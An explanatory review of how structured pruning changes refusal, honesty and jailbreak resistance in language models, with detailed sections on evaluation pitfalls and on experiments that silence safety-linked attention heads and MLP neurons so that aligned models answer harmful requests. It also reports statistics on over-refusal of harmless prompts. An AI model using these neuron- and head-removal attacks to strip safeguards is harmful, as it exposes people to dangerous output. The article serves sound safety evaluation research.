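# How Structured Pruning Affects Refusal, Honesty and Jailbreak Resistance in Language Models

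## What structured pruning removes and what safety training adds

Structured pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting whole components. In a large language model, these components are attention heads, neurons, hidden dimensions or entire layers. The smaller model needs less memory and computation, so developers use pruning to fit models onto cheaper hardware. They choose what to delete by estimating how much each component contributes to the model's general performance.

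Many language models in public use have gone through safety training, which teaches them to answer truthfully and to decline harmful requests, even when a user tries to trick them. Pruning changes the weights those behaviours depend on. A pruned model may keep its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests but refuse fewer harmful requests, and a safety test of the parent model (the model before compression) would not reveal the change. Whether a pruned model needs its own safety evaluation depends on how often this happens and under which kinds of pruning.

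### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. It passes the hidden state through a stack of layers that all have the same shape. Each layer has two parts, which *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes for models built like Meta's Llama.

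The attention part carries information from one token to another. It has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. A head uses the queries and keys to compute how much weight each token should get, then takes the weighted average of the values. An output matrix combines the results of all heads and maps them back to the hidden dimension. Deleting a head removes its columns from the query, key and value matrices and its rows from the output matrix. This is more complicated in the many recent models that use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) claims that existing head-removal methods do not work on such models at all.

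The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It widens the hidden state, applies a gate, and narrows the result again:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each entry of the widened list is a neuron. The MLP is typically about four times as wide as the hidden state and holds most of the parameters, which is why *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) prunes the MLP and not attention.

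Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, deleted 40% of the neurons in every layer, leaving 4,916 in each. In the formula above, a neuron is one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix. Martra had to delete the same neurons from the gate and up matrices, because the two widened lists must have the same length to be multiplied entry by entry. Software usually stores these two matrices transposed, so programmers speak of deleting rows from them. Each of the three matrices shrinks from 8,192 to 4,916 along one side and stays at 2,048 along the other, which cuts the MLP of one layer from about 50.3 million weights to 30.2 million. The whole model loses less than 40% of its parameters, since Martra left the attention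 heads as they were.

All layers take their input from the same hidden state and add their output to it, so a hidden dimension has to be removed from every layer at once, whereas a neuron can be removed from a single layer. *UltraBERT* (2026), which narrows a text encoder from 2,048 hidden dimensions to 1,024, therefore adds up each dimension's scores over all layers, but scores heads and neurons within their own layer. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, instead describes rotating the hidden state so that most of the variation falls into a few directions, then dropping the rest.

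Whole layers are the simplest parts to remove. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so when a layer is removed, the hidden state passes to the next layer unchanged. Yamamoto, de Alcantara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compressing LLMs with MoP* that the neighbouring layers still fit together because all layers share the same dimensions.

### Kinds of pruning

Some pruning methods delete components from the model, while others leave the components in place and only set weights to zero. The safety literature relies heavily on the second kind.

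| Kind | What goes | Matrices afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Individual weights, anywhere | Same size, scattered zeros | Magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda |
| Semi-structured (N:M) | Weights in a fixed local pattern, such as two in every four | Same size, regular zeros | SparseGPT and Wanda in 2:4 or 4:8 form |
| Structured, width | Heads, neurons or hidden dimensions | Narrower | LLM-Pruner, SliceGPT |
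| Structured, depth | Whole layers | Same size, fewer of them | ShortGPT |

Scattered zeros save little in practice because ordinary hardware still multiplies by them. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a pruned Polish model, notes that unstructured pruning typically needs special hardware or software to speed up a model. Some chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta can exploit the 2:4 pattern, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). A structurally pruned model runs faster on standard hardware, but the same paper notes that, without further training, structured methods are more prone to accuracy drops than unstructured ones. A safety result for a model with half its weights set to zero therefore does not carry over to a model with half its neurons removed.

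Structured methods also differ in how they shrink a model. According to *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026), LLM-Pruner traces which parameters depend on one another and removes them as a group, SliceGPT projects the weight matrices into a smaller space, and ShortGPT discards the layers that change the hidden state least. Width pruning allows a much finer choice because it selects among thousands of neurons instead of a few dozen layers, and Yamamoto and colleagues report that it tends to preserve performance better. Depth pruning often gives the larger gain in speed because a model computes its layers one after the other.

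### Calibration data and retraining

A pruning method scores each component and deletes those that score lowest. Most methods compute the scores by running the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes the method behind NVIDIA's Minitron models, which uses 1,024 samples. It scores a head by the size of its output, summed over the samples, a neuron by its activation, and a hidden dimension by the output of the normalisation steps between the parts of a layer. For whole layers, one of the two scores tested is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states entering and leaving the layer, so a layer that barely changes its input scores close to zero. The method then ranks the components of each type and cuts the matrices down to the chosen size.

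Some methods use no calibration data. Martra scored each neuron by the spread between its largest and smallest weights in the gate and up matrices. The choice of score matters a great deal, since pruning 10% of the neurons by any of three other weight-based scores wrecked the same model.

Ranking components one at a time also rests on an assumption, namely that the damage from deleting several of them is the sum of the damage from deleting each. Xu, Shi and colleagues show where it fails. Let $y_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ over the calibration text and $w_i$ its row in the down matrix. The expected squared error from deleting a set $S$ of neurons is

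$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} (w_i^\top w_j)\,\mathbb{E}[y_i^\top y_j].$$

The terms with $i=j$ are the usual scores for deleting one neuron at a time. The other terms measure interactions between pairs of neurons. If such a term is positive, deleting both neurons does more harm than their separate scores predict. This can happen when each neuron compensates for the loss of the other, so that both have low separate scores. If the term is negative, the errors from deleting the two neurons partly cancel.

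The choice of calibration text matters especially for safety. Developers usually draw it from general pretraining data; the Korean model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) used 1,024 such examples. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) warns that a set that small may miss much of a model's knowledge. Harmful requests followed by refusals are presumably rare in it, so a component used mainly for refusals could score low and be removed. This is an inference, but other work shows that the choice of text changes the result. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), a reasoning model pruned with its own reasoning traces as calibration data performed 30.9% to 47.7% better than one pruned with C4, a standard web corpus. Those figures are for unstructured and semi-structured pruning. *NIRVANA* (2025) finds that structured pruning also depends heavily on the calibration data, and that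 adding more examples sometimes made the pruned model worse.

Pruned models are usually retrained, because their remaining weights are adjusted to components that no longer exist. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that LLM-Pruner's recovery step takes three hours on 50,000 samples and keeps 94.97% of the parent's performance after 20% of the parameters are removed. Muralidharan and colleagues used far more data, retraining their 8-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens, but this was still a small fraction of the 8 trillion used to train its parent. They used distillation, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce the parent's probabilities for the next token.

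Retraining can reverse the ranking of pruning methods. Muralidharan and colleagues cut a model of 15 billion parameters to about 8 billion in two ways and measured the distillation loss, which is the gap between the pruned and original models' predictions. Removing only neurons and heads gave an initial loss of 5.07, compared with 6.33 when they removed hidden dimensions as well. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, removing only neurons and heads gave the higher loss, 0.42 compared with 0.37. A measurement taken straight after pruning may therefore be a poor guide to the model that a developer would release.

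Retraining does not always repair the damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) further trained a Minitron model that had lost half its layers and had since been trained on about 94 billion tokens. Its score was 49.2% of the parent model's on school mathematics problems and 34.3% of the parent's on a programming test.

The content of the retraining data and the timing of safety training matter at least as much here as the number of tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues retrained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Mistral instead pruned a base model, distilled it, and then gave each smaller model instruction and preference training. In that order, pruning can't damage safety training because none has happened yet, though the smaller model might still learn safe behavior less well.

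### What safety training adds

A base model has learned only to continue text. To turn it into an aligned model, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests, developers first train it on example answers, including refusals to harmful questions. They then often train it on preferences between answers, either through a separate reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly (direct preference optimisation).

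Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and aligned models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the aligned version in none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested newer base models on 200 direct harmful requests and found that a Qwen model already refused 97.5%, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%, perhaps because developers now filter pretraining data or add safety examples to it. Alignment raised all three rates. In such models, some of the refusal that pruning might remove predates alignment.

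A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. A high rate is desirable only if the model still answers harmless requests, but safety training can make it refuse some of those too, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question that an aligned model may decline because of its wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the training data, where the model learns to refuse in response to cues in the harmful examples, some of which are harmless in themselves. Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

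A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model comply with a harmful request. Some jailbreaks append a string of characters optimised by an algorithm, and others use a second language model to reword the request until it succeeds. As *Mask2Shield* (2026) notes, all of these change the input and leave the model's parameters alone, whereas pruning changes the parameters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that get a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues use this term only for prompts with an attack and call the rate without one the "harmfulness rate", but *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also applies "attack success rate" to plain harmful instructions.

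A low attack success rate can mean that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or merely that it has become reluctant to answer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tested for this reluctance after applying a new safety-training method, using 1,000 prompts that only seem toxic. The trained model refused 66% of them, but the original model had already refused 53%, so the method accounted for 13 percentage points. Pruned models also need to be compared with the models they were pruned from.

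Truthfulness needs a separate test, usually TruthfulQA, which *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes as 817 questions about common misconceptions. Instruction training also seems to improve truthfulness, though less than it improves refusal. On one multiple-choice version of the test, Martra's unpruned Llama-3.2-1B base model scored 0.377, and the instruction-trained version scored 0.438.

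### Three possible outcomes

Retention, the pruned model's score divided by its parent's, lets us compare losses in safety with losses in ability. If pruning lowers a model's knowledge test score from 60% to 54% and its refusal rate from 95% to 57%, the model has retained 90% of its knowledge score and 60% of its refusal rate. This ratio doesn't work for attack success rates because an aligned parent's rate may be zero, so we have to subtract the parent's rate from the pruned model's instead.

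Pruning may weaken safety behaviour more than general ability, as in that invented case. We would expect this if refusal depends on a few components that contribute little to ordinary text. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes safety alignment as potentially highly sparse.

Pruning may instead weaken general language ability and refusal alike. Refusing a harmful request takes some understanding of it, so a model that gets worse at understanding language should get worse at recognizing harmful requests at about the same rate. Martra calls uniform degradation the prevailing assumption in compression research.

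Pruning may instead strengthen safety behaviour. Reducing a model's capacity can act as regularisation, removing accidental patterns that the model memorised in pretraining. A developer can also choose calibration data that favour the components that safe answers depend on, as *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) does for a model that handles images and text.

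## How a damaged model can look safe on a safety test

Researchers compare a model's safety scores before and after pruning to tell these outcomes apart. Most safety tests come from work on undamaged models, which write fluent text and refuse in familiar phrases. A pruned model may do neither, so its score can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. These errors can make a damaged model look either safe or dangerous.

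### Broken text

A model that can no longer write sentences can't explain how to build a weapon, so many scoring rules count its output as harmless. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which tests a way of controlling what a model writes, uses a grading instruction that gives 0 to both refusals and "collapsed or repetitive" output, so a model that writes only gibberish gets the same score as one that refuses every harmful request.

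A pruning experiment in *Mask2Shield* shows how misleading a safety test can be when a model is damaged. The researchers took a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with extra safety training and ranked its MLP neurons by how differently each one responded to harmful and harmless prompts. They removed increasing shares of these neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, and gave each pruned model the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. A classifier counted the harmful answers, and a separate language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was valid text.

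| Neurons removed | Answers counted as harmful | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 313 | 313 of 313 |
| 1% | 2 of 313 | 313 of 313 |
| 2% | 11 of 313 | 313 of 313 |
| 5% | 18 of 313 | 213 of 313 |
| 10% | 16 of 313 | 0 of 313 |

In the 10% row, the model had stopped producing language, and the sample outputs repeat one short pattern for hundreds of characters. Its attack success rate of 5.1% is therefore meaningless, as *Mask2Shield* acknowledges, but without the last column it would look slightly better than the rate in the row above. The 5.8% rate in the 5% row may also be misleadingly low, because it is a share of all answers, including invalid ones. If all 18 harmful answers were among the 213 valid ones, the rate among valid answers was 8.5%.

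The classifier also counted 16 of the invalid answers as harmful, so broken text can raise or lower a score. Keyword matching is especially likely to count broken text as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the rule as counting an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of the listed refusal phrases. Gibberish rarely contains one. Scores on a finer scale have a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), some pruned models answered jailbreaks with nonsense, yet their StrongREJECT scores often differed only modestly from those of the unpruned models.

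Researchers can check validity without a second language model. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) drop an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences appeared earlier in that answer, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. They set these limits using undamaged models, whose answers pass 92% to 100% of the time, and they report the safety figures together with the share of answers kept.

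The filter used by Azizi and colleagues catches repetition, but a model can pass it and still be useless. As a control experiment, they removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary small language model. With only a quarter of its layers left, the model looked safer because it was scored as refusing 95.3% of harmful prompts, up from 80.3%, and as giving harmful help on 4.7%, down from 8.9%. But it solved none of the school mathematics problems it was given, down from 73.3%, and was also scored as refusing 99.4% of harmless prompts, up from 5.3%. They describe the result as a model that neither refuses nor helps.

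With three quarters of its layers left, the same model had a refusal rate of 96.5%, but that rate covers only the 57 of its 260 answers to harmful prompts that passed the filter. Short refusals may also pass such a filter more easily than long answers, which have more room to become repetitive.

### Errors in detecting refusals

Even when a model's answer is fluent, a person or program has to judge whether it is a refusal. The simplest detectors search for stock phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces one such list, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A harmful answer that contains "never" therefore counts as a refusal. The opposite error, counting a failed attack as a success, matters most when successful attacks are rare. Human annotators in that work found only 48 successes among 1,040 answers. If a detector wrongly flagged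 5% of the other 992 as successes, it would add about 50 false successes and roughly double the measured rate.

Phrase matching can detect refusals reasonably well if someone checks its results. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) removes whole layers from four small models and counts an answer as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appears in its first 300 characters. One of the researchers labelled 240 answers by hand without knowing which model had written them or how the detector had classified them. The hand labels matched the detector's on 92% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. The detector was right about 94% of the answers it flagged as refusals (its precision) and found 88% of all refusals (its recall). The researchers also fixed a bug that had made it miss refusals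 with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses.

How much such errors matter depends on whether they change with compression. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work this out for quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision and removes nothing. Let $\pi$ be a model's true refusal rate, $s$ the detector's recall, and $c$ the share of non-refusals that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate is then

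$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi).$$

With subscript 0 for the parent and 1 for the compressed model, the measured change is

$$m_1-m_0=(s_0+c_0-1)(\pi_1-\pi_0)+(s_1-s_0)\,\pi_1-(c_1-c_0)(1-\pi_1).$$

The first term is the true change multiplied by a constant. If the detector is better than chance, that constant lies between 0 and 1, so error rates that are the same for both models can shrink a real change but can't create or reverse one. The other two terms appear only when the error rates differ between the models, and they can create or reverse a change. For example, the parent and the pruned model might each refuse 90% of harmful prompts, but the pruned model might phrase its refusals less predictably. A detector that finds 95% of the parent's refusals and 80% of the pruned model's, with no false alarms, would give refusal rates of 85.5% and 72%, a 13.5-point drop that comes entirely from the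 detector.

Something similar has happened with another kind of compression. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, left a model's weights unchanged but discarded 70% of the stored keys and values it uses to look back at earlier text. On 200 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% according to a keyword detector, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% according to a trained classifier. A human annotator read the 56 answers that the two labelled differently and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were refusals without the usual phrases.

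The gap between the detectors disappeared when the prompts were short, and on a different set of harmful prompts both recorded a drop of 4.5 points. A keyword result may therefore reflect a real loss of refusal or just a change of wording, and the only way to tell is to read some of the answers.

Abbas and colleagues estimated how much of a measured effect came from detector error. They tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, at full precision and in two quantized versions. Their first keyword detector had 33.3% recall on a hand-labelled sample that deliberately included its known failures. A corrected version, which scanned the whole answer and recognized both straight and curly apostrophes, reached 80.0%.

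To estimate the true rates, the researchers sorted all 12,480 answers into four groups according to the outputs of the corrected detector and a safety classifier. Two annotators had labelled a sample of the answers, which gave the share of true refusals and of harmful answers in each group. The researchers then weighted these shares by each group's size at each precision.

The corrected detector showed refusals falling by 4.7 points under 4-bit quantization. Correction with human labels reduced the fall to 3.6 points, because the detector had missed refusals that accounted for the other 1.1. Harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, since about 1.0 point of the fall came from answers that neither refused nor did harm. Quantization did weaken refusal in these models, but treating the detector's figure as the rise in harmful answers would overstate that rise by about 80%.

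These estimates assume that the share of harmful answers within each group is the same at every precision, which the data can't confirm. If the share were 2.6 points lower in the 4-bit models, the estimated rise would disappear. The labelled answers put the shift at 4.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from −23.1 to 31.0, too wide to rule out such a drop. The annotators also agreed only moderately before they settled their differences (kappa 0.38). The direction of the effect is better supported, because a second, larger classifier found the same direction as the corrected detector in all eight models.

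A single accuracy figure for a refusal detector is not enough to judge how well it works on pruned models. Dhoka and colleagues labelled answers from unpruned, pruned and retrained models, but the detector's recall of 0.88 is for all these answers together, so it is unclear whether the detector missed more refusals after pruning.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Over-refusal can also make a damaged model look safe. One variant of the training in *Mask2Shield* omits the step that preserves ordinary answers. After the pruning attack, a Qwen model trained this way gave no harmful answers to the 313 test prompts, but 73 of its 100 answers to school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases.

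Azizi and colleagues therefore report a refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones:

$$D=\Pr[\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful}]-\Pr[\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless}].$$

The gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Cutting Qwen3-1.7B down to a quarter of its layers reduced the gap from 0.750 to −0.041.

The gap between refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts still hides the individual rates, which a developer may want to see. In the layer-removal study, the unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, while one pruned and retrained version refused 50% and 6%. The gaps are almost equal, at 46 and 44 percentage points, even though the pruned model refused only about half as many unsafe prompts.

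An average over several models can also hide large changes in individual models. Abbas and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless XSTest prompts written to sound dangerous. The overall refusal rate was 18.6% before 4-bit quantization and 19.1% after it, but one Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

Harmless prompts also reveal when an automatic judge is unreliable. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, the judge wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to plain harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the share of answers it flagged was within one percentage point of the share that were not refusals. The judge was detecting whether the model had answered, so the study discarded the attack success rates it produced. The paper also warns that a broken safety evaluation tends to report that no attack succeeded, which gives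 nobody a reason to look for the bug.

### Chance floors

A model can score well above zero on some safety tests even after losing the ability being tested. Dhoka and colleagues used 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest prompts and averaged the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 1 on the unsafe prompts and 0 on the harmless ones, which averages to 0.5. A model that answers everything or refuses at random also scores 0.5. If the parent model scores 0.83, the pruned model's retention therefore can't fall much below 60%, however badly it is damaged, unless it does worse than chance.

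Subtracting the chance score from both models removes this floor:

$$\text{corrected retention}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{parent score}-\text{chance}}.$$

The unpruned Llama-3.2-1B had a balanced score of 0.83. After the researchers removed two of its sixteen layers, without retraining, it kept 75% of that, or about 0.62. The corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.62-0.50}{0.83-0.50}\approx 0.36,$$

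which Dhoka and colleagues report as 0.39 because they used unrounded scores. The model had lost about 60% of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, compared with the 25% that raw retention suggests. The balanced score equals $(1+D)/2$, so corrected retention is simply the pruned model's refusal gap divided by the parent's.

Correcting for chance changes how safety compares with general ability. The same pruned Llama kept 43% of its score for following instructions, a test on which random guessing earns nothing. It kept 75% of its raw safety score, which is much better, but only 39% of its corrected safety score, which is about the same. Across all four models in the study, retention ranged from 75% to 85% for raw safety scores and from 29% to 64% for corrected ones.

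The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 200 prompts, a score of 0.62 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07. Dividing by 0.33 increases that to about 0.2, so the 39% could plausibly be as low as 20% or as high as 60%.

Models can also score points by guessing on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, and how many they get can depend on the order of the answers. When asked to pick from lettered options, small models sometimes choose by position. On HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct and an invented answer, Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% with the correct answer first and 0.5% with the order reversed, because it chose the first option almost every time.

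Quantization to 4 bits changed this position preference in all eight models, upward in five and downward in three. One version of TruthfulQA lists the correct answer first in its published order. On TruthfulQA, lettered scoring detected a significant change in 10 of 32 comparisons. Scoring each answer by its probability, without showing the model the other options, detected none in 48 comparisons. Researchers who compare a pruned model with its parent on a lettered test that lists the correct answer first could mistake a change in position preference for a change in truthfulness.

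### Sample size and paired tests

Aligned models give few harmful answers, so a change in their attack success rate is hard to detect. Suppose that pruning raises the rate from 5% to 8%. A researcher who gives each model a separate sample of prompts, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many prompts per model:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.05(0.95)+0.08(0.92)\big]}{(0.08-0.05)^2}\approx 1{,}050.$$

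Common test sets are much smaller. The chance of detecting this rise is about one in two with AdvBench's 520 prompts and about one in three with StrongREJECT's 313. A finding of "no significant change" on such a set is weak evidence that pruning did no harm.

Testing the original and pruned models on the same prompts helps because some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and both models tend to fail on the hard ones. A paired comparison counts only the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. If pruning had no effect on the overall refusal rate, changes from refusal to compliance should be about as common as changes the other way. McNemar's test measures how unlikely an imbalance at least as large as the observed one would be in that case.

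Suppose the pruned model newly complies with 4% of the prompts and newly refuses 1%. The net rise in compliance is still three points, but with pairing, about 430 prompts are enough to detect it. The fewer prompts change outcome between the two models, the fewer the test needs. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 12% of prompts would change outcome, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

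A real model's responses can change on many more prompts than the change in its overall refusal rate suggests. When Abbas and colleagues quantized Gemma-3-1B to 4 bits, its rate of non-refusal rose by 6.2 points, but the outcome changed on 17.7% of the prompts. About 12% of prompts went from refusal to non-refusal, and about 6% went the other way. Someone comparing only the overall rates would miss that the model had also begun to refuse some requests it used to answer.

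A model that gives no harmful answers on a test can still give them in use. If its true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the chance that it gives none to 300 prompts is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate after such a result is therefore close to 1%, and in general it is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmful requests would give 10,000 harmful answers. This limit holds only if the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the limit for 300 prompts rises to about 1.2%.

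### A checklist for reading a result

- Find out what the researchers removed, from which model, and whether they retrained it before the test.
- Look for the share of valid answers at each level of pruning. If it is low, neither the refusal rate nor the attack success rate can be trusted.
- Check whether a person read some of the answers, from the pruned model as well as the parent.
- Read the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts separately.
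- Before comparing retention on two tests, subtract the score that a model would get by chance on each.
- Count the prompts, and see whether both models received the same ones and how many answers flipped in each direction.
- If the paper reports no harmful answers, divide 3 by the number of prompts to see what rate it has ruled out.

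## Experiments that delete single heads and neurons

The suspicion that pruning could remove safety behaviour comes largely from experiments in which researchers disabled a few parts of an aligned model. They chose those parts for their effect on refusal, as an attacker might. A developer compressing a model chooses which parts to remove based on general performance, so these experiments show more about the worst that pruning could do than about its usual effect.

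### Individual weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues set individual weights to zero in the chat versions of Llama 2. This was unstructured pruning, although they call the weights "neurons". The 7-billion-parameter model originally answered none of 100 harmful requests. After they removed fewer than 3% of its weights, without retraining, it answered over 90% of them.

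The model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before the edit. That loss may be larger than it looks, because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A fall to 0.50 would remove about 40% of the model's accuracy above chance. A related edit, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of single entries, reduced safety with less effect on ability. The model then answered 71% of the harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

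Removing less than 1% of the weights weakened refusal in a way that a test using only plain harmful requests would have missed. The pruned models still refused most of those requests, typically answering fewer than 30%, but they answered nearly all of them when the researchers added a jailbreak string or changed how the models sampled words. The models' accuracy stayed above 0.53.

The choice of weights mattered a great deal. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing 10% of the weights at random also took accuracy below 0.50 and noticeably weakened safety. This control removed a larger share of the weights than the main experiment, so it doesn't show what removing 3% at random would do. The researchers also removed between 10 and 300 of the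 model's 1,024 attention heads. At any given accuracy, this produced fewer harmful answers than removing individual weights.

### Attention heads

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one attention head of the same Llama model for each harmful request. A single head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, yet the average attack success rate on three test sets rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, another model built on Llama 2, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. They also disabled each of the Llama model's 1,024 heads in turn, and most had a negligible effect, so the result depends on which head is disabled.

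The altered Llama model lost little of its ordinary ability. On five multiple-choice tests, it typically scored higher than the same model pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda. Disabling more than about three heads sometimes made the model produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as harmless, so the attack success rate fell again. The rate also depended on the prompt format. It rose from 0.04 to 0.64 with a simple template and no system prompt, the standing instruction that developers place before a conversation. With Meta's official format and default system prompt, it rose from 0 to more than 0.3.

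Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, silenced up to 200 heads in four models from the Llama and Qwen families, choosing the heads separately for each of 50 harmful prompts. Silencing even a moderate number of heads substantially increased the number of answers that a safety classifier labeled harmful. For example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads silenced, Llama-3-8B gave detailed harmful instructions in response to a prompt it had previously refused.

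At around 200 heads, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. One Qwen model replied that it was not sure what the user meant in 4% of cases after losing 100 heads and in 46% after losing 200. A keyword detector could easily count that reply as a refusal because it begins with "I'm sorry". The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no ability tests on the damaged models, so it is unclear how much of the rise would follow from losing any 50 heads.

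In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, by contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 safety-linked heads from each of three models. At most one refusal turned into compliance, and removing 20 random heads changed none.

### Silenced heads and misdirected heads

This conflict may arise partly because "disabling" a head can mean different things. In one version of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the chosen head weight all available tokens equally but still let it pass its result to the rest of the model. In the other, they kept the head's normal attention pattern but shrank its output almost to zero. The rise from 0.04 to 0.64 comes from the version with equal weights.

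The table shows how much disabling one to five attention heads changed the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-chat on two sets of harmful requests.

| What happened to the heads | Same heads for every request | Heads chosen for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted all tokens equally, still contributed | +0.58 to +0.72 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Contributed almost nothing | −0.01 to +0.03 | +0.03 to +0.45 |

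Pruning deletes a head's output, so the lower row applies. It also removes the same heads whatever the user asks, so the left column applies. The change in the lower-left cell is close to zero.

A plausible explanation is that when one head adds nothing to the hidden state, the other heads and the MLPs still supply enough information for a refusal. A head that averages over all tokens still adds a signal, which later layers process as usual, but that signal no longer picks out the harmful part of the request.

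The comparison has weaknesses. The two rows may describe different heads, because the ten heads that mattered most under one treatment overlapped very little with the top ten under the other. In Vicuna, silencing a fixed set of heads did raise the attack success rate by 0.04 to 0.16, which on one of the two test sets was about as much as giving all tokens equal weight raised it.

Huang and colleagues also silenced heads, but harmful answers increased. They removed more heads than the other two studies and chose a new set for each prompt. The right column of the table suggests that choosing heads for each request makes silencing more harmful. Zhou and colleagues found the important heads mostly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found them in middle and later layers, so their criteria for importance probably pick out different things.

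The evidence suggests that a well-aligned model can lose a fixed set of up to about 20 heads with little effect on refusal. A compression method that removes 20% of the heads in a model of this size would delete about 200, which these experiments don't test.

### Neurons and MLP layers

Deleting a small, fixed set of MLP neurons has a much clearer effect. *Mask2Shield* summarises two published attacks that do this. One removes neurons in five rounds of 1% and reaches an average attack success rate of about 95%. The other removes fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in the layers it targets and averages 76.9% across more than 20 open models.

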